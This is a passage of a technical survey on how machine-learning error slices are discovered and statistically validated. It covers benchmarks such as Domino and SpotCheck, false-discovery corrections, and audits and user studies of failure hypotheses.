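Precision-at-10 is still common. Konforti and colleagues, for example, use it to compare CB-SLICE with Domino. Zhang and colleagues explain that a method may split one true slice into several groups or merge several true slices into one group, so recall depends heavily on the rules for matching groups to slices.

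Some planted slices are easy to find. The Domino paper includes a simple baseline that ignores what the images look like and sorts the examples by true label and prediction, which gives four groups for a yes/no task. On correlated slices in photographs, this baseline scored higher than Domino's clustering algorithm. In the necktie example, the group of all false alarms would already consist largely of people with glasses. Correlated slices make up 57% of the benchmark, so a method could score well on it without clustering well. Domino had a much clearer advantage on rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, where its average precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best algorithm using the same embeddings.

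Because a trained model may also have weaknesses nobody planted, Eyuboglu and colleagues ran a second set of tests with simulated predictions. For photographs, the simulated model was right 75% of the time outside the planted slice and 40% of the time inside it, with the other errors scattered at random. Methods often scored higher on the simulated models than on the trained ones. This may be because the simulated models had no other failures to find, but their planted failures were probably also more severe, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

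### SpotCheck and its measures

Plumb and colleagues went further in their 2022 framework, SpotCheck, by using synthetic images. Each image has a plain or speckled background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text, which vary in size, colour and texture. The model's task is to detect whether there is a square.

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 configurations, each with its own dataset and trained model. Six to eight features vary in each dataset, and each model has one to three planted failures. Each failure is a group of images defined by five to seven features, such as "a striped orange square with text on a speckled background". The researchers planted it by giving every training image in the group the wrong label. They then checked that the model was almost always wrong inside the planted groups and about 99% accurate outside them, which makes further hidden failures unlikely.

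SpotCheck compares reported groups with planted failures using two measures:

precision = images in both the reported group and the planted failure ÷ images in the reported group

coverage = images of the planted failure that appear in the reported groups belonging to it ÷ images in the planted failure

A reported group belongs to a planted failure if its precision is at least 0.8, and a method has found the failure if coverage is also at least 0.8. The discovery rate is the share of planted failures found, and the false discovery rate is the share of counted groups that belong to no planted failure.

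For example, suppose a model has two planted failures, A and B, with 100 images each, and a method returns five groups that do not overlap:

| Reported group | Images | From A | From B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | Belongs to A |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 0 | False |
| 3 | 40 | 38 | 0 | Belongs to A |
| 4 | 100 | 9 | 70 | False |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | False |

Groups 1 and 3 together cover 83 images of A, so the method has found A. It has not found B, because only 70% of group 4 comes from B. The discovery rate is therefore 50%, although a person looking at group 4 might well recognise the failure.

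Three of the five groups (60%) are false. But SpotCheck counts down the list only until it reaches the discovery rate, here after three groups, so its false discovery rate is 33%. Plumb and colleagues did this because each method could return up to ten groups when there were at most three failures, and counting all ten would have been too harsh. Someone who read the whole list would still see all three false groups.

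### Results on drawn shapes and photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Some planted failures were broad, such as "zebras", and others were narrow, such as "elephants with people". Photographs are harder to control than drawn shapes, and only 65 of the 90 models learned all their intended failures. The researchers used only those 65, and lowered both matching thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5.

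They also ran a smaller test on OpenImages, another photograph collection. Models had to tell birds from other animals, and the planted failures were on particular kinds of bird. The thresholds for this test were 0.5 for precision and 0.3 for coverage.

| Method | Shapes: discovery rate | Shapes: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
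| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Every method found far fewer failures on COCO than on drawn shapes, despite the looser thresholds. Discovery rates were higher on OpenImages, but that test required less coverage and included only broad failures. The differences between PlaneSpot, Domino and Spotlight on OpenImages were about as large as the standard errors.

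The low false discovery rates on drawn shapes are weak evidence about real use. They exclude runs that found nothing, so Barlow, which found the fewest failures, probably had the most runs excluded. The models also made almost no mistakes outside the planted groups, which left few stray errors that a method could combine into a false group. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate the rate for photographs, because those models may have had natural failures that nobody had listed.

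### What lowered discovery

All four methods found a smaller share of the planted failures when a model had more of them. On drawn shapes, the false discovery rate also rose as the number of failures went from one to three, and real models may well have more than three.

Narrow failures were also harder for all four methods to find, except for Spotlight on drawn shapes. Plumb and colleagues tested the number of failures and their narrowness separately because, when they tried to plant more failures in one model, it was less likely to learn the narrow ones. A simple comparison would have mixed the two effects. The kind of feature mattered too, as all the methods had trouble with failures that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

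Many misses happened because a method put two planted failures into one group. On average, 57% of the images in failures that PlaneSpot missed were in such merged groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. A group split evenly between two failures has a precision of 0.5 for each, so SpotCheck counts it as false even if the model gets every image in it wrong. The researchers inspected PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten configurations with the most merging. In eight of them, the planted failures were easy to tell apart by eye, so the merging came from the clustering step rather than the embedding.

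The methods' settings made a large difference. Plumb and colleagues tuned one setting per method on 20 extra configurations, where they could compare each result with the planted answer:

| Method | Setting | Poor choice: discovery rate | Best choice: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Weight on the model's confidence | 0: 0.57 | 0.025: 0.95 |
| Spotlight | Minimum size of a region | 4%: 0.48 | 1% or 2%: 0.88 |
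| Domino | Error weight γ | 5: 0.48 | 10: 0.72 |
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the decision tree | 3: 0.07 | 11: 0.48 |

Barlow's designers used trees of at most three levels, but at that depth it found only 7% of the planted failures here. The results on drawn shapes depend on tuning against a list of true failures, which someone examining a real model does not have. Spotlight's two best settings had the same discovery rate but differed in how well they found broad and narrow failures, so a single setting may not be enough for a model that has both.

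### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compared several of these methods on 886 publicly available settings from the Domino benchmark. They also introduced a method of their own, MCSD. It links each example to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding and looks for a set of examples with high losses and many links to one another. These are the results for precision-at-10:

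| Method | Correlated | Rare | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, came last in this comparison. In all three comparisons (Domino's, SpotCheck's and this one), the researchers running the test had designed the winning method.

The number of planted failures may explain part of the reversal. Plumb and colleagues report that the Domino benchmark plants one failure per model. In their own COCO tests, Domino found more than PlaneSpot when a model had a single broad failure, and PlaneSpot found more when it had several.

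The choice of embedding may explain more of the difference between PlaneSpot's and Domino's results. PlaneSpot uses the embedding of the model under study, while Domino uses one from a separate model. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that, on photographs in the Domino benchmark, using the trained model's own embedding instead of CLIP lowered precision-at-10 by nearly 15 points. But when Plumb and colleagues made the same switch on SpotCheck, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80. They suggest that CLIP suits photographs better than drawn shapes.

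Another possible explanation is that SpotCheck's planting method favours PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which rely on the model's own embedding. A model that has learned to give the wrong answer on one particular group must be able to distinguish that group, so its embedding will probably keep the group separate. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that was trained on few examples of a rare group. In line with this explanation, the Domino paper also found that the model's own embedding did much better on correlated slices, where the model had learned to use the second feature.

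Scores for one method also vary widely between datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Domino's precision-at-10 was perfect on Waterbirds but only between 0.24 and 0.27 on NICO++, in which the researchers had planted correlations between objects and their surroundings. A newer method, FACTS, matched Domino on Waterbirds but scored between 0.56 and 0.62 on NICO++, so tests on Waterbirds alone would have shown no difference between the two methods.

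### How closely planted failures resemble natural ones

Plumb and colleagues tried less artificial ways of planting failures in 50 further configurations. When they removed a group from the training data, none of the 50 models developed the intended failure. Mislabelling 30% of the group's images produced the failure in five models, and mislabelling half of them produced it in 36. Only mislabelling the whole group worked every time, and probably few natural failures arise that way. The researchers leave open whether failures planted by mislabelling differ from natural ones in ways that affect the search.

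Natural failures can be much milder than planted ones. Earlier research had suggested that an image classifier recognised tench, a freshwater fish, partly by the hands of the person holding it. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new images each of tench held by people, in nets and underwater. The classifier was right on all 40 of the held fish, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. Its accuracy was about 12 points lower for fish underwater than for held fish, whereas accuracy in SpotCheck falls from about 99% to almost zero.

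Natural failures can also lack clear edges. One classifier was less confident about baseball gloves in photographs taken away from a baseball field, but also in many similar photographs taken on one. Another failure, frisbees with no people or dogs nearby, appeared as scattered points on the map instead of a cluster. Algorithms that look for dense groups would probably have more trouble finding such failures than planted ones, so discovery rates from these benchmarks may be too optimistic. But natural failures can also lower the measured rate, since a method may use up its ten groups on real weaknesses that the researchers did not plant.

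Yu and colleagues object that benchmarks based on existing labels miss any pattern the labels do not record. Their own results include a likely example. They trained a model to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs, this time without altering the data. Among people without blond hair, MCSD returned a group of women in photographs with a vintage, twentieth-century look. The model was 76% accurate on this group, compared with 98% on all people without blond hair. The dataset's 40 labels cover features such as hair colour and glasses but not the style or age of a photograph, so a benchmark built from them could not include this group as a correct answer. If the benchmark penalised unmatched groups, it would count this one as a false finding.

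Two correct lists of failures can also disagree. Suppose a model fails on every image that contains a circle, text or both. These failures can be accurately listed as "images with a circle" and "images with text but no circle", or as "images with text" and "images with a circle but no text". If half of all images contain a circle and half contain text, independently of each other, the second list would have a discovery rate of zero under SpotCheck's rules when the first is the answer key. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by requiring any two planted failures in a model to differ on at least two shared features, but natural failures may not be so distinct.

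*HiBug2* (2025), which defines slices by combinations of tags, reports that repairing a model on one weak slice also improved performance on other slices that shared some of the same tags. Several slices may therefore come from one underlying weakness, so the number of slices found is not necessarily the number of separate faults.

To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset in which experts drew the failure categories from real mistakes by object detectors. The researchers then replaced every prediction outside those categories with the correct answer, so the answer key covers every failure left in the data. But the categories include only failures the experts noticed, and the correction also removes the scattered errors that a method would have to distinguish from systematic failures in ordinary use.

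## How chance and selection produce false slices

A reported group can look like a failure category even when the model does no worse on that kind of input than on others. This happens when a method picks out only the failed members of a group on which the model mostly succeeds. It also happens when a search examines many groups and reports the one where the model happened to make the most mistakes.

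### Groups made only of failures

Plumb and colleagues describe a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of "zebras with people". A method designed to return images with a high error rate may return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong. If there are 200 photographs of zebras with people, the user then sees 20, all misclassified, and would naturally conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. If its accuracy on zebras in general is also 90%, zebras with people are not a failure category.

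A statistical test on the returned images would not reveal the problem, because the method chose them for their errors. *Tacet* (Abuah, 2026) makes the same point with two clinical trials. One reports on patients over 65, whom the researchers could identify from enrolment records before treatment began. The other reports on patients who responded to treatment, which the researchers could only know from the results. Both trials can report identical statistics, so a reader can't tell from the statistics alone which trial chose its patients by their results.

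*What Is Wrong with My Model?* proposes measuring accuracy on every example that fits the group's description, which avoids the problem. Slice Finder and SliceLine do this automatically, because their slices contain every row with the chosen properties. They can still report chance differences because they compare so many slices.

### The largest of many differences

Suppose an auditor sorts a model's answers by 40 properties, such as whether the question mentions a date, and none of the properties has anything to do with the errors. The auditor tests each one at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of appearing linked to the errors. On average, 40 × 0.05 = 2 properties will be false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%.

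Forty properties also form 780 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would add another 39 false alarms on average.

Chance differences can also be large when there are few examples. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) took 57 benchmark questions that a language model had answered and randomly shuffled the questions' properties. For one in 20 of these meaningless properties, the error rates of questions with and without the property still differed by more than 32 percentage points.

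### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. It keeps the model's errors fixed and reassigns the property to different examples, without changing how many examples have it.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 8 wrong. Six of the questions mention a date, and the model gets 5 of those wrong. Its error rate is 83% on questions with a date and 21% on the rest, a gap of 62 points. There are 38,760 ways to choose 6 questions out of 20. In 672 of them, the model got exactly 5 of the 6 wrong, and in 28 it got all 6 wrong. No other choice gives a gap this large in either direction, since even 6 correct answers would give a gap of only 57 points. The p-value, the share of choices with a gap at least as large as the observed one, is therefore 700 ÷ 38,760, or 1.8%.

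This is fairly strong evidence if the auditor considered only dates, but weak evidence if dates were the most striking of 40 properties, each true of six questions. If all 40 properties were independent of each other and unrelated to the failures, there would still be about a 52% chance that at least one had a p-value of 1.8% or less.

The test also assumes that the wrong answers could equally well have fallen on any of the questions. If ten of the questions concern the same document, a model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong. Shuffling the questions individually would then count one misreading as ten separate pieces of evidence.

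### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 properties, each needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false report below 5%, but it misses many real differences.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank:

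limit = rank ÷ number of tests × target false discovery rate

It finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and reports that result and all those ranked above it. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated this with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which made 15 comparisons of what happened after treatment. These are the ten smallest p-values, with limits for targets of 5% and 10%:

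| Rank | p-value | Limit at 5% | Limit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | 0.0133 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | **0.0133** | 0.0267 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | 0.0467 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | 0.0533 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | **0.0600** |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.0333 | 0.0667 |

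Nine comparisons have p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0033 keeps three of them. Benjamini-Hochberg with a 5% target keeps four, and the fourth is the difference in deaths, the result that mattered most. With a 10% target, it keeps all nine.

The limits come from estimating what share of the differences that pass are false. If none of the 15 differences were real, an average of 15 × 0.0095 = 0.1425 would pass a cut-off of 0.0095 by chance. Four passed, and dividing 0.1425 by four gives an estimated false share of 3.6%. At a cut-off of 0.0459, 0.69 would pass by chance and nine passed, which gives 7.6%. The procedure uses the highest cut-off for which this estimate stays within the target.

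Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the false discovery rate for independent tests, and later work extended the proof to some kinds of dependence. Slices usually overlap, so their tests are rarely independent. When no real differences exist, every reported slice is false, so controlling the false discovery rate also limits the chance of reporting any slice.

Both corrections need to know the total number of tests. Slice Finder may add more combinations as it runs, so Chung and colleagues use alpha-investing. This method starts with a small budget of permitted error, stakes part of it on each test as the significance threshold, and adds to the budget whenever a test passes. The order of the tests can therefore change which ones pass. In Abuah's example, two comparisons have p-values of 0.002 and 0.014. If the stronger one comes first, it passes and raises the next threshold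 from 0.0125 to 0.0188, so the weaker one passes too. If the weaker one comes first, it fails at 0.0125, and only the stronger one passes. Slice Finder orders slices by size and effect size, so the order depends partly on the results, which may weaken the method's guarantee on error.

### Why confirmation needs held-out data

These corrections limit how many false slices a search reports, but they do not correct the measured size of the gap. The measured gap reflects both the model's real weakness on a slice and chance variation in the sample. Because the search picks the slices with the largest measured gaps, it favors those where chance made the model look worse, so the measured gap is usually too big. Fresh examples from the slice give a fair estimate because they were not used to select it.

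Held-out data also reduces the number of tests the auditor has to correct for. If a search through 40 properties leaves three candidates, the auditor can test only those three on the held-out examples and correct for three tests.

This protection weakens if the auditor uses the held-out data repeatedly. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who builds a classifier from 10,000 random attributes. The labels were also random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined the best 500 into a classifier that appeared to be 63% accurate on both sets. Because the analyst had used the held-out data to choose the attributes, it was no longer an independent test of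 the classifier. An auditor who rewords a hypothesis until it passes on the same held-out questions makes the same mistake.

Dwork and colleagues suggest revealing as little as possible about the held-out data. With one of their methods, the analyst learns only whether a result on the training data roughly agrees with the held-out data, and sees a deliberately noisy figure when it does not. They also show that the risk of false findings from reusing held-out data depends on how much the analyst has learned from it. Ten yes/no answers have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences, so they can lead an analyst with a fixed way of working to at most 1,024 different next hypotheses, and correcting for 1,024 tests would cover them all.

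### JANUS: shuffled properties as a yardstick

Repantis and colleagues combine a comparison against chance with a held-out check in JANUS, a procedure for deciding which proposed error patterns to report. The auditor first fixes a list of yes/no properties and divides the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set. For each property, JANUS calculates the gap in error rate between discovery examples with and without it. It then creates decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their labels across the examples. A decoy has no real connection to the errors, so its gap shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

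For any minimum gap, JANUS estimates the false share as follows:

estimated false share = number of real properties × share of decoys that pass ÷ number of real properties that pass

This is the same reasoning as Benjamini-Hochberg, with the share of decoys in place of the p-value cut-off. Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. About 10 × 8 ÷ 200 = 0.4 properties would have gaps that large by chance, so the estimated false share is 0.4 ÷ 6, or 6.7%. JANUS sets the minimum gap to the smallest value that keeps this estimate at or below 10%.

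JANUS then uses the held-out set to test the properties that passed. It confirms a property if the same group still has the higher error rate, the gap is at least 10 points, and both groups contain enough examples.

#### The controlled audit

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions they had designed. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to find a project's renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed only one lookup, from project to code, while others needed three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model got 58 wrong, in several cases returning a vendor or subsidiary key from partway along the chain.

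The list had 10 properties, five of which were combinations of the other five. JANUS confirmed six:

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap in discovery set | Gap in held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusingly similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
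| Long chain, confusingly similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six patterns involve long chains and probably reflect one weakness. Long chains in running text have a lower error rate than long chains overall, so that combination passed because of the chain length, not the formatting. The sixth pattern is a strength, since the model did better when the needed rows came late.

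The result shows that JANUS can recover a very large difficulty that researchers built into the questions, but JANUS tests only the properties it is given, so this is not evidence that it can find an unknown difficulty.

#### Two public benchmarks

The next two audits used existing benchmarks. One used 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require facts from several paragraphs, and the other used 115 multiple-choice questions about long documents from LongBench v2. The model got 44% of the MuSiQue questions and 51% of the LongBench questions wrong. JANUS tested properties such as question length and the number of distracting paragraphs, 7 on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench, and none got past the discovery stage.

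SliceLine still returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench. One LongBench group combined a shorter document, many words shared between question and document, and few names and similar phrases. SliceLine searched combinations that were not on JANUS's list, so JANUS did not show that these groups were false. Nobody has confirmed them either, and a search through many small combinations would probably find some groups with high error rates by chance.

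An earlier version of the LongBench audit shows how much a gap can shrink on held-out data. In the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points, but only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. Questions with that property, many names and similar phrases, had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. The p-value of 0.008 looks convincing alone, but because it was the smallest of 34, Benjamini-Hochberg would have selected the property only with a false discovery rate target of 28% or more. In the held-out set, the gap was 5 points. A small real difference is still possible, but most of the 36-point gap was probably luck.

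#### False reports

JANUS did no better than standard methods in these audits. Permutation tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, at a target false discovery rate of 10%, selected the same six properties as JANUS in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks.

To count false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors across the examples so that no property had any real connection to them. They did this 50,000 times for each audit and recorded how often each method reported at least one pattern:

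| Audit | JANUS, discovery only | JANUS, after held-out check | Benjamini-Hochberg, discovery only | Benjamini-Hochberg, after held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The held-out check removed most false reports for both methods, but JANUS still made more, mainly because it used few decoys. The LongBench audit had 41 properties and 100 decoys. If a meaningless property has a larger gap than all 100 decoys, the estimated false share is zero and JANUS selects it. With 141 independent gaps of the same kind, the largest would belong to one of the 41 properties 29% of the time, close to the 23% observed. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the rate of confirmed false patterns on LongBench from 8.4% to 3.7%.

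#### Missed patterns

Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property actually raised the error rate. When the property raised the rate by 5 to 15 points from a base of 40%, JANUS confirmed it in 0.4% to 9.7% of simulations. JANUS reached an 80% confirmation rate only when the true gap was about 36 points in the controlled and MuSiQue settings, and about 46 points in the LongBench setting. The absence of confirmed patterns on the two benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no moderate weaknesses there.

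### How many examples a test needs

Small samples are the main reason for these misses. Suppose a model fails on 50% of the questions in a slice and 40% of the others, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With equal numbers in both groups, the usual approximation for the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

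The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The middle term is the random variation in the two error rates, and the last term is the square of the gap. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

If the slice is one of 40 candidates, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.125% and raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.23. The auditor then needs about 810 examples per group. If an earlier search has reduced the list to three candidates, the auditor needs about 510 per group for the held-out test, plus examples for the search itself.

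Most slices are much smaller than the rest of the data, which raises the total number of questions needed. If the slice is a tenth of the questions, a single test needs about 2,170 questions, 217 of them in the slice. With 40 candidate slices, the total rises to about 4,600. JANUS had 80 discovery examples in the controlled audit, or about 40 per group. By the same approximation, a single test of that size has 80% power only for gaps of about 30 points or more.

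JANUS's held-out rule requires an observed gap of at least 10 points, so a true gap of exactly 10 points passes only about half the time, however many examples there are.

### Hypotheses that nobody has counted

An auditor who tests 40 labelled properties knows how many comparisons to correct for, but that number is unknown when a person or language model reads wrong answers and describes a pattern in them. Suppose a reader sees ten wrong answers, notices that six mention rivers and proposes that the model fails on questions about rivers. If six had mentioned dates, the reader would have proposed dates. The reader wrote down one hypothesis but would have accepted many other patterns. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths. It can happen even when the reader is honest, because the reader never consciously tests the alternatives.

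Rewording a slice's description adds candidates. If "questions about rivers" does not fit well, the reader can try "European rivers" or "rivers that cross a border", and one of these may fit the errors in that sample by chance.

One remedy is to fix the wording of each hypothesis before looking at the test data, and to correct only for the number of hypotheses tested. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) does this to find how further training or editing changes a model's behaviour. The method sorts prompts into groups and gives a language model sample responses from the old and new versions for each group. The language model writes one hypothesis per group about how the two versions differ. A second language model, which isn't told which version wrote each held-out response, then uses the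 hypothesis to judge which version it came from. The method applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the results, counting one hypothesis per group however many ideas the first model considered.

The procedure does not always find something. An average of 108 out of 135 hypotheses passed for a model trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, but none passed on the same prompts for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. On a different set of prompts, about 10 out of 50 passed for the Harry Potter model.

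A hypothesis can pass this test without being an accurate description. Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt a known personality, then generated hypotheses from groups of prompts about other traits. Nearly all the hypotheses passed, but only 65% of the groups produced one that described the personality. The other groups usually produced hypotheses about a related trait, which still helped tell the two versions of the model apart.

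Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often language models report false patterns when they search without statistical tests. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which an image generator draws cats of one colour unusually often. The researchers rechecked every reported pattern with 100 fresh queries and estimated that an investigator agent had false discovery rates of 27% on text tasks and 53% on image tasks. Asking the target model about its own behaviour produced higher rates, 93% and 67%.

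Their remedy uses e-values, which measure evidence as winnings from a bet. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the assumption that there is no pattern. If there is none, the expected final amount is at most $1, so a large sum is evidence of a pattern. One way to convert a p-value into an e-value is 0.5 ÷ √p, which turns 0.01 into 5. The auditor can multiply e-values from successive batches of queries, so three batches with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The auditor can therefore keep testing a promising hypothesis without invalidating the result.

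A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called eBH, controls the false discovery rate even when the hypotheses overlap, but the auditor must set the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. With a maximum of 40 and a 10% target, the auditor needs an e-value of 400 to report a single hypothesis. If the search tests only 10 hypotheses, a maximum of 10 would have required an e-value of just 100. Adding eBH to the searches lowered the average false discovery rate to 2% or less on text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on image tasks, but it also reduced true discoveries by 36%.

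Madras and colleagues designed DISCO, a method that can use the actual number of hypotheses tested. Early results might influence how many hypotheses the search goes on to test, so in DISCO's basic version the model that picks the next hypothesis receives only a rough category for the strength of evidence so far, not the target's outputs. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis after three batches or once its e-value reaches 50. With the same number of queries, DISCO made about seven true discoveries per run on both text and image tasks, compared with two to three for the investigator agent with eBH. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was about 1%.

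A simpler rule that tested each hypothesis separately, without correcting for how many it tested, did almost as well on these tasks. But in simulations where real patterns were rare, the simpler rule exceeded the target false discovery rate, while DISCO did not. The correction therefore matters most when an auditor searches a model with few real failures.

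## What people and models conclude from a group of failures

A developer can act on a group of failures only after someone has described what the failures have in common. Most tests of slice discovery methods skip this step, because the researchers planted the slice themselves and can score the group directly. In their 2023 user study, Johnson and colleagues had people describe groups of a model's naturally occurring failures, then checked how many of the descriptions were true.

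### Fifteen readers and 180 hypotheses

The model detects everyday objects in photographs from COCO. Johnson and colleagues picked five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and counted only misses as errors, meaning photographs where the model fails to find an object that is present. For each object, they took the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. They also drew four groups at random from the misses, to imitate a developer who reads through unsorted errors. This gave 60 groups, 20 from each source.

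The 15 participants were computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. Each examined 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw the model's overall accuracy on the object, 40 random photographs of it, and 20 photographs from the group with the errors outlined in red. They then wrote one description of where the model fails, marked the photographs that fit it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three participants described each group, which produced 180 hypotheses.

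To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit the description, without knowing how often the model had failed on them or which method had prompted the hypothesis. They then compared the model's accuracy on this sample with that on the 100 photographs CLIP ranked closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on its sample. The researchers found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 hypotheses, so they checked only the other 136.

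| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Domino's advantage over random misses was statistically significant at every threshold the researchers tested, from 10 to 40 points. PlaneSpot's advantage over random misses was significant only at 30 points. The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot was not significant at any threshold, so the study does not establish that Domino is better.

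Domino's contribution is the improvement from the 35% baseline for random misses to 73%, because people can sometimes spot what the misses have in common without any algorithm. If a model does badly on some kind of photograph, that kind will be common among its misses.

### Coherence did not predict correctness

Participants found the groups from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random ones, and their descriptions fit more of the photographs. For the algorithms' groups, however, the number of photographs a description fit had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was true. Its correlation was 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with whether the gap exceeded 20 points. Hypotheses whose descriptions fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about these groups.

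Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms may return mainly the failed members of a group, as in the example of the zebras with people.

This weakens a common kind of evidence for slice discovery methods, which is that the groups they find look coherent. Spotlight's designers, for example, argued that their method was better than a competitor partly because the examples in each of the competitor's groups seemed to have little in common. The participants' descriptions fit PlaneSpot's groups as well as Domino's, but fewer of the PlaneSpot hypotheses were correct. The two methods would have appeared equal if they had been compared on coherence alone.

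With only about 85 hypotheses, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.3. Coherence may also matter at the low end, since the random groups were the least coherent and led to the fewest correct hypotheses. The result shows only that, once an algorithm has produced a group that can be described, a description that fits the group better is not much more likely to be true.

### Several people reading the same data

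Two annotators compared the three participants' hypotheses for each of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three participants meant the same thing for 10 groups (25%), including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. Two of the three agreed on 18 groups, and all three differed on the other 12 (30%).

Some of these differences were probably small. The annotators' instructions treated "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" as different descriptions, although many photographs would fit both. But two hypotheses counted as the same if either annotator thought so. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 120 pairs, so requiring both to agree that the hypotheses matched would have shown even less consistency.

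The groups themselves may have caused some of the disagreement. In a pilot study, participants who could write whatever they liked often named two themes at once, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. The main study required a single theme, so participants who noticed the same two themes in a group could give different but correct answers. In the tests on drawn shapes, PlaneSpot in particular often merged two planted failures into one group.

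The tools people use also affect what they find. *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* describes an experiment in which 60 people looked for gender bias in the same image-captioning model, each using one of three interfaces: a plain baseline, one that let them hide parts of an image, or one that let them filter the captions. Hiding parts of an image helped people test which visual details changed a caption, while filtering revealed broader differences in the language the model used for men and women.

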